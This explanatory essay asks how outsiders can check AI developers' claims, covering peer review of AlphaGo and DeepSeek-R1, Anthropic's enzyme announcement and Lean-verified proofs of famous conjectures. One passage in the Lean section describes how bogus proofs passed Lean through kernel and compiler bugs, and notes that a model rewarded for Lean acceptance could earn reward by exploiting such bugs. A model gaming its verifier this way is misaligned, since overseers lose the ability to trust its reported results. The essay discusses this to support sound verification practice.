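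DeepMind submitted a paper in November 2015, and *Nature* published it about eleven weeks later, at the end of January 2016 (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). Computer scientists could then read how the program worked, and Go players could study its moves. The paper also reported 494 wins in 495 games against other Go programs, so poor play by Fan that week could not explain AlphaGo's success. It also reported two losses to Fan in faster, informal games.

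But the paper gave little reason to think that AlphaGo could beat the best player in the world. It rated the program at about 3,140 points, compared with Fan's 2,908, while ranking lists of the time had Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, at around 3,500. With a gap of 360 points, AlphaGo should have won about one game in nine against Lee. Lee expected to win their match 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost it 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, in front of a worldwide audience.

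DeepMind had improved AlphaGo since October, so Lee faced a version that the paper didn't describe. The paper had convinced experts that the October result was genuine and explained how DeepMind achieved it, but only the match showed how strong AlphaGo had become. Nobody had to trust DeepMind or *Nature* to believe the match result, because Lee chose his own moves and badly wanted to win.

Over time, publication also let outsiders test DeepMind's methods. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, in 2017, and outsiders built their own versions from the description. Facebook's version won all twenty of its games against top professionals (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). A successful rebuild is far better evidence for a method than a referee's approval, but it is possible only if the developer has disclosed the method.

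### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. It had trained R1 to reason through problems largely by rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek submitted a paper on R1 to *Nature* in February, and the journal published it on 17 September, after eight referees had examined it. R1 was probably the first major large language model to go through peer review.

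*Nature* published the exchange between the referees and DeepSeek. The referees wanted to know more about R1's training data and safety, and whether test questions had leaked into its training. They also objected to language that made the model sound human. DeepSeek toned down that language, explained its precautions against leaked questions and added a safety evaluation. It also disclosed that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it was built on.

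The referees also raised a rumour that DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but conceded that some of the web pages its base model learned from contained text written by other companies' AIs. It didn't release its full training data, so the referees couldn't check. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be certain that the denial was true, but found it plausible, mainly because other laboratories had got similar results from DeepSeek's recipe without copying (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

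The review improved the paper, especially on safety, but added little to what experts already believed about R1's ability. People had downloaded the model millions of times and could test it themselves. A company with a transformative AI probably wouldn't release its weights, so its referees would have to rely much more on what it told them.

### Google's chip-design paper

When outsiders can't run the same system, a paper's results can end up in dispute, as happened with another *Nature* paper. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described a Google AI that places the large blocks on a computer chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. The main comparison used Google's own AI chips, whose designs are trade secrets. Google released some code in January 2022,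 but at first without a model already trained on earlier chips.

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California San Diego, had praised the paper in a commentary in *Nature* before trying to replicate it. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial software and a search method from the 1980s mostly did better than Google's released code. It also found that Google's procedure began with a rough layout from commercial software, a step that Google's paper hadn't described. In September 2023 *Nature* withdrew Kahng's commentary and attached a note to Google's paper warning that critics had questioned its claims.

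A year later *Nature* removed the note and published the authors' addendum, which described their method in more detail. Google also released a trained model. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean complained that Kahng's team had skipped the training on earlier chips, had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, and had stopped training too soon. They added that Google had used the method in three generations of its AI chips. Igor Markov, another critic, continued to dispute the results. He worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, so both sides had a commercial interest.

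Google was right that a replication which leaves out an important step is a poor test of the method. But Kahng's team couldn't use Google's trained model, because Google hadn't released it. If Google uses the method in its chips, its engineers presumably find it useful, but that doesn't show that it beats the alternatives, which is what the critics doubted. Five years after publication, and despite an addendum, an outsider still can't repeat the original comparison.

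### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares of gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

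Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge genetic database for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that could plan and carry out tasks themselves, worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and picked twenty for closer study. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

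SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions mentioned unknown partner genes but not repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent read the DNA letters directly and noticed a short pattern that repeated at regular intervals. It measured the spacing, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for the human scientists.

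Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and between 3 and 21 repeats, and occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists already knew about the enzyme, so the claim to a discovery rests on the repeats and the neighbouring gene. ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

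The laboratory evidence is still limited. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's staff re-examined measurements that other researchers had published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many short RNA molecules during an infection. The staff then put the repeats into ordinary laboratory bacteria, which also made the short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. ART's function is unknown, and Anthropic still described it that way when it revised its post on 7 October.

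With the announcement, the company released a preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues are more careful than Amodei was on X. They suggest in the abstract that a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme, and they make no claim there about gene editing. Referees might have made the preprint more careful still, but they have no control over a chief executive's posts.

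Anthropic showed the work to at least one eminent outsider before releasing it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and thought they deserved further investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. His opinion is worth having, but Anthropic chose whom to quote and could have left an unfavourable comment out of its press release. A referee who thought the work was weak could have delayed publication.

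Other specialists mostly agreed with Zhang that ART was interesting but objected to how Anthropic had presented it. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, quoted in Salon, thought that ART's architecture resembled CRISPR's but that there was no evidence it functioned similarly.

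They disagreed more about how much credit Claude deserved. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw "a real shift" in an AI that could follow a broad instruction and use its own judgment about what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. In his view, AI is very good at this kind of search when experts direct it.

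### The Copenhagen group's claim

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He said his team had been studying the system for years, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre himself had given it drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems.

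He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and admitted he couldn't prove it had. He suggested that Claude might have been trained on information about his research, or that Anthropic's scientists might have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" implies. He considered the second explanation more plausible.

Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' transcripts, according to NDTV. NDTV adds that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Anthropic didn't respond to CNN's request for comment.

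Coincidence is also quite possible. Finkelstein noted that research groups often converge on the same result, and Amodei himself mentioned a Stanford team that independently described a similar but distinct system. Many people were evidently searching the same kind of data.

If Mestre is right that the findings match, ART is more likely to be real, because a second group had noticed the same thing. His claim weakens Anthropic's case on authorship and on whether Claude was first. It would count against Claude's ability only if Claude had learned the answer from him or Anthropic's scientists had steered Claude to it. If Claude found the repeats without help, it took 21 hours in a field where specialists had spent years.

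Peer review might have uncovered the problem earlier, but only by luck. A literature search wouldn't have turned up an unpublished dissertation, but few people study these enzymes, so an editor might well have sent the manuscript to someone in Copenhagen or someone who knew the group. To find out whether Mestre's work had influenced the search, a referee would have needed more than journals usually ask for: Anthropic's prompts, the full records of the agents' work and some way to check the training data.

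### What Anthropic published next

In late October Anthropic announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company that used Claude to coordinate experiments at eleven outside laboratories. Its technical report, which is also awaiting peer review, describes an antibody treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy. Seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones.

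Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) lists weaknesses that a referee would object to. The researchers chose which mice to treat by litter instead of at random. They also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the others, and moved the colony in between. Some of the difference in strength could therefore have come from the litters, the new housing or a change in how staff ran the test. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing these weaknesses, and a good referee would probably ask them to repeat the experiment with random assignment.

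In November Anthropic released another preprint, on vaults. These hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures were discovered in 1986, and their purpose is still unknown. Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in many bacteria and in viruses that infect them. This time the company did much more laboratory work. Its researchers put candidate genes into bacteria. Fifteen yielded protein that the team could purify, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles. The team also worked out the three-dimensional structure of one of these particles.

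Outside experts were again complimentary but careful. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas wasn't surprised by the search results, because earlier studies had hinted at them, and considered the experimental confirmation the real advance. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University thought the work relied at least as much on traditional biology as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults, had joined the project as an adviser a month before. He found the result exciting but couldn't easily tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Referees who see only the manuscript will find this harder to judge than an adviser to the project did.

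### Should a developer wait for peer review?

The chemist Simon Maechling mocked the enzyme announcement on X, writing that nobody knew what Claude's discovery did, "but we already have the press release," in a post that Salon reproduces. Many scientists would prefer companies to wait until referees have approved their work. A six-month delay would not invalidate a sound result, but investors and journalists react to an announcement within hours, long before specialists have read the paper, and a later correction rarely gets as much attention.

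Peer review is slow compared with AI development. The R1 paper appeared seven months after DeepSeek submitted it, and by then the company had released an improved R1 and a newer model. Developers now sometimes replace their best systems within weeks, so a peer-reviewed paper will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

A company's newer models can usually do most of what its older ones could, so a careful study of an old model still gives a rough minimum for what a new one can do. Discoveries made with the old model also remain valid after it is replaced. But the study is weaker evidence about the new model's safety, because the new model may behave dangerously in ways that the old one never did.

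A more serious problem with waiting is that the people who need to prepare would lose time. If a company really had an AI that could transform the economy within two years, a seven-month review would use up almost a third of the time governments had to respond. Officials could instead act on provisional evidence during the review.

For most claims, the best compromise is to release a preprint at once, submit it to a journal the same day, and claim no more in public than the preprint supports. Anthropic took the first of these steps with ART, and specialists identified the main weaknesses within days, far sooner than a journal would have. But they could not make the company answer them, whereas a journal editor could have refused to publish until Anthropic explained how its scientists had chosen their instructions and what they already knew about Mestre's work.

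Publishing the method is a separate problem because referees ask for enough detail to let others repeat the work. For a transformative AI, that detail could amount to instructions for building another one, which would help rivals and might help people who want to misuse it. A developer could instead publish the results and a full account of its testing, but withhold the training method.

Journals sometimes publish a paper without the code behind it. In May 2024, *Nature* did this with a paper on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of biological molecules. An earlier version of AlphaFold had already proved itself in a blind assessment, but more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, mainly because they couldn't test the new program properly or build on it. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. A developer that withheld its methods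 because they were dangerous would have a better reason than DeepMind did, but its referees would have just as little information.

How much the secrecy matters depends on the claim. In the chip-design case, the claim was about the method, and withholding parts of it left critics and authors arguing for years about whether anyone had tested the right thing. With ART, a referee can judge whether the repeats are new and whether the RNA measurements are sound without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude. Similarly, when a computer has checked a mathematical proof, referees can concentrate on whether the theorem is new and important. But if a company claims that its system can do nine months of research in a day, referees who can't see the method or run the system can judge only whether the company's tests were well designed, and have to trust that it reported them honestly.

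## Results that anyone can check

Outsiders need to trust a developer much less if it publishes a checkable result, meaning one that is hard to produce but that others can easily verify without relying on whoever produced it. In 2020, for example, Fabrice Boudot and his colleagues found the two prime numbers whose product is a particular 250-digit number. The search would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes on a laptop, which takes a fraction of a second.

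Multiplying the primes together shows that they are the correct factors. It is also good evidence that the team can factor large numbers, but only because someone else, RSA Laboratories, chose the number and published it as a challenge decades earlier. A team that picked its own number could have started with two primes and multiplied them together.

Some results are hard to produce and also hard to check. Aaronson's *Updates!* describes a Chinese quantum-computing experiment with 3,050 photons. The experimenters believe ordinary computers can't match it, but checking the outputs directly would take an ordinary computer an exponentially long time, so skeptics must rely on indirect arguments.

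A checkable result also reveals little about how it was produced. For example, readers can learn nothing about Boudot's software from his primes. A company worried about thieves and rivals can therefore publish such a result at far less risk than publishing a training method or the model itself.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every step of a mathematical proof is supposed to follow from earlier ones, so in principle anyone can check it. In practice, experts may need months to read a long proof, and they overlook mistakes. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) now develops it.

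Suppose a mathematician wants Lean to check that if *a* divides *b* and *b* divides *c*, then *a* divides *c*.

1. She writes down the definitions. "*a* divides *b*" means that there is a whole number *k* for which *b* = *a* × *k*.
2. She writes the theorem as a formula.
3. She, or an AI, supplies a proof. It takes the number *k* for which *b* = *a* × *k* and the number *m* for which *c* = *b* × *m*, and offers *k* × *m* as the number that shows *a* divides *c*. For harder theorems people use tactics, which are small programs that search for the steps.
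4. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of every step.
5. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, goes through the record and accepts a step only if it follows by one of a few fixed rules. Here it confirms that *c* = (*a* × *k*) × *m* = *a* × (*k* × *m*).
6. Lean lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof depends on.

The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who found it or how. If a tactic has a bug or an AI makes a mistake, the record will contain a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel will reject it. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

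Formalising a proof (rewriting it in Lean) used to take people a long time. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers with a few spare hours at weekends worked through the prime number theorem piece by piece. AI has made this much faster. Anthropic has announced a complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines.

### What Lean leaves to people

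Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the announced result. For example, the twin prime conjecture, a famous hard problem in number theory, is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If a file defined a prime as any odd number, it could contain a one-line proof of that statement, and Lean would be right to accept it.

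Real mismatches are usually less obvious. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something different in Lean. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0.

The best protection is for someone other than the prover to write the statement beforehand. The Lean FRO launched a tool called Comparator for this purpose in June 2026. The skeptic writes a short challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the prover supplies a separate solution file. In the Lean FRO's example, the solution may use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the tool's instructions, if the check succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, assuming that the kernel is correct and that the solution's code can't escape the sealed-off environment it runs in.

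People can also get a false theorem past Lean by exploiting bugs in the software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof only a few lines long that Lean appeared to accept. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one operation on a piece of text, the definition gave an empty text while the compiled code gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was sound, and the proof's list of axioms revealed the trick because it included an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted.

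In a more serious case in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted Kumar's file. The file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the kernel bug worked even through Comparator.

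Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of an obviously false statement and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Less than a week earlier, they had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*).

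Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for malicious proof attempts, which are meant to trick the system, than for honest ones, which may contain ordinary mistakes. A proof written by an AI should get the stricter checks even if its developer is honest. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output, a file that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real proof.

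### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and gives another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, there is a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from the usual estimate.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic began working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 6 October 2026. He reached the decisive idea on 15 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. On 20 November he released a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

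Nobody can read that much code, but people can read the statement it proves. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, and it was already in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share. In words, it runs roughly as follows: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it a value by convention and the statement leaves that point out.)

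The definition of the zeta function also has to be right. Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if they had made a serious mistake. They couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit a proof that didn't exist yet.

Dozens of people recompiled Alpöge's files within a day and found no errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the most detailed records. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, hit its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. He also tried using the proof to derive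 other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a sensible way to look for a mistake in the wording.

On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the shared library, endorsed with "full confidence" a joint statement certifying both the formal statement and the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't interfere with them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument (Mint, 2026).

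The Lean FRO benefits from the publicity, and its donors include Amazon and an AI company called Harmonic. This matters little here because people with no connection to the organization ran the same checks.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This is slightly more likely than it sounds, because bugs in two checkers had let Kumar's file pass both four months earlier. But developers had since fixed those bugs, and an incorrect Riemann proof would have had to pass at least four checkers. Mathematicians also already believed the hypothesis was true, whereas Kumar's file contradicted what nearly all of them expected. The remaining doubt about the proof is very small.

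The joint certification covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's records also cover a more general version for Dirichlet L-functions, which help describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The records don't cover the broader conjectures that some mathematicians call the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, and the release did little to explain it. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. He admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since released a draft explanation. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that mathematics produces understanding as well as results, and asks that specific authors take responsibility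 for the correctness of their results. Alpöge put his name to the proof, but for now he, like everyone else, relies on Lean for much of his confidence in it.

The same day, Stanford's Ravi Vakil posted a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis without AI. Within hours, Vakil said readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians will need much longer to decide whether Masullo's draft is right than they needed for Alpöge's proof, even though the draft is far shorter.

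The timing also attracted suspicion, because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge had asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce the proof so close to the listing. Commercial pressure could explain why he released it without a paper, but so could fear that a rival would announce a proof first, and neither motive affects whether the proof passes a checker.

Anthropic revealed almost nothing about its technology. Alpöge's announcement didn't even identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

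### The exponential time hypothesis

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, both said that Lean had verified the results. These claims were harder to judge than the Riemann proof, mainly because nobody had agreed on the formal statements beforehand.

The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, the problem is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. With faster methods, each extra switch multiplies the work by only about 1.3. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can get this factor below some fixed number greater than 1.

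The companies' papers both describe an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

√(log *n*) grows faster than log log *n*, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. The factor for each extra switch therefore approaches 1, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI's Lean file proves a weaker theorem than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this is still enough to refute the hypothesis, since √(log *n*) eventually outgrows (log log *n*)² too. But if we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant factors that both bounds leave out, the exponent in the paper stays below *n* once there are more than 65,536 switches, while the exponent in the Lean file does so only when the number of switches has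 almost 20,000 digits. The Lean file is enough for the refutation, but anyone who wants the faster algorithm still has to rely on the paper.

Anthropic's Lean file proves its paper's main theorem for an idealised machine that theorists use in proofs, but the paper gives the running time for something more like an ordinary computer. OpenAI's files have the same gap. Moving an algorithm from one kind of machine to the other normally slows it by far too little to affect the refutation of the hypothesis, but at first neither company had checked that step in Lean. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported on 6 November that he had closed the gap for both, using tools that Claude wrote. Some of his connecting steps are still in ordinary prose, and he worked from modified copies of the companies' files.

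According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and that it knew of no person who had done so. OpenAI named nobody who had made this comparison for its own proof. The article's headline is misleading, because Lean's kernel checked every deduction. Copies of the model checked whether the Lean file and the paper claim the same thing. If the model misread a definition while writing the file, a copy could easily misread it the same way while checking, so the copy's approval adds little.

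A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both formal statements by hand, but he didn't compare them with the papers either. That comparison should be a small task for a specialist. Anthropic kept the file containing its statement short so that a person could check it.

Anthropic appointed no reviewers, whereas OpenAI had recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an outside review, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They weren't paid and signed no non-disclosure agreement. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis in public, while the other two had proposed it, so the panel at least wasn't one-sided. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that academics still criticised OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers.

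The reviewers began by warning readers that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim." Paturi added, in an AFP interview carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that a company's announcement can't substitute for the community's assessment. By 28 November, a month after the announcements, the reviewers had issued no report and set no date for one, though they had proposed holding an online meeting before the end of the year.

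Other specialists have been less patient. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Bill Gasarch, hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". In a later post, Fortnow and Gasarch assumed that the proofs were correct and discussed the consequences. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

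Fortnow is probably right. Two companies reached the same running time, and Lean accepted a proof from each. The remaining risk is mostly that both files misstate the problem, which is possible but would be surprising. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, but it had no Lean proof. Babai repaired the error within days. The reviewers are still right to withhold certification, because their endorsement would mean little until they had compared the statements.

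### Navier–Stokes, the October papers and Yang–Mills

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can. By the company's account, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which adds up to roughly a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

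Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had resolved several closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa (Quanta Magazine). Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had started only after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The rumours were wrong about Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). In the bitter dispute that followed, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had given its models the two mathematicians' prompts or proofs (Scientific American, 2026).

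Even if Bubeck is right, the rumour probably helped, because it is easier to commit 10,000 agents to a problem if you have reason to think that AI can solve it. This affects only how much credit OpenAI deserves, not whether the theorem is true.

OpenAI formalised its whole result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The result therefore has much better support than an ordinary preprint, even though mathematicians found the argument almost impossible to follow. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

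On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.) Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can start by checking whether the formal statement is right and whether the theorem matters. Otherwise, somebody also has to read the argument. At a week per paper, 300 such papers would take one specialist nearly six years. A developer that wants experts to take its results seriously would do better to formalise them all and properly explain the ten most important.

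A result from November 2026 shows why people should read a theorem before trusting headlines about it. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei. To solve the prize problem, mathematicians must construct the theory rigorously in four dimensions and prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The November result doesn't include a proof of the mass gap, so it doesn't solve the prize problem even if it is correct.

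### From a correct theorem to a capable system

A Lean proof gives extremely strong support to one of the four links in a developer's claim, the result itself. Given a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an outsider can be more confident of the result than of almost any other that a referee has approved.

Lean doesn't record who wrote a proof, so authorship needs other evidence. When a proof settles a famous open problem, hidden human help can explain less of the result, because nobody had a solution to give the model. But people can still choose the approach. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Anthropic reports that its model worked on the exponential time hypothesis with no human input, but outsiders have no other evidence of this.

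A spectacular proof is also evidence of ability, especially when it is unexpected. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But a single proof is only one success, and the company may not mention its failures. The October papers are better evidence that OpenAI's model can do research in many parts of mathematics.

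Computer-checked proofs are weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics, because being easy to check also makes them easy to train on. A company can have a model attempt millions of proofs and reward it whenever Lean accepts one, without paying anybody to mark the answers. It can't do this with business strategy or hospital management. If AI improves fastest where computers can mark its work, checkable results will come mostly from the fields where AI is strongest and will make it look more broadly capable than it is. Redwood Research found that models can handle far longer software tasks when the results are easy to verify, which fits this explanation.

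*Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, takes the Riemann proof much more seriously. He wrote that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sign chosen in advance deserves more weight than one chosen afterwards. But the people who chose this one probably expected that only a very general intelligence could prove the hypothesis, and a system that had practised mainly on checkable problems might prove it without being so general.

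None of these theorems does much to establish sufficiency. Knowing how many primes there are doesn't help anyone find the secret factors that protect online communications. Impagliazzo expects that refuting his hypothesis would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone, though Williams thinks it could eventually lead to much more efficient computing. Mathematics could probably best transform the economy through AI research, much of which involves mathematical optimisation. A developer that wants to make this argument should show that its model speeds up AI research, because proving a theorem in number theory wouldn't show that.

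### Outside mathematics

Mathematical results are the easiest to check because people can state a theorem completely, and its truth doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world. Nobody needs a laboratory or has to wait for an outcome to check one.

Software comes closest, because a programmer can use Lean to prove that a program meets a specification. Microsoft has verified cryptographic algorithms this way. Specifications cause the same trouble as formal statements, but more often. Someone who asks for a sorting program might specify that the output must be in order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then meet the specification. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a program that people have to find pleasant to use. Developers usually rely on tests instead, but a program that passes a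 thousand tests may still fail another.

Security flaws are easier to verify, because anyone with the affected version of the software can run a demonstration and see it work. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw behind its fake Fermat proof, and readers could reproduce the proof on their own computers. Since publishing a serious flaw would help criminals, a developer can first publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from its report. Once the software's makers have fixed the flaw, the developer releases the report, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

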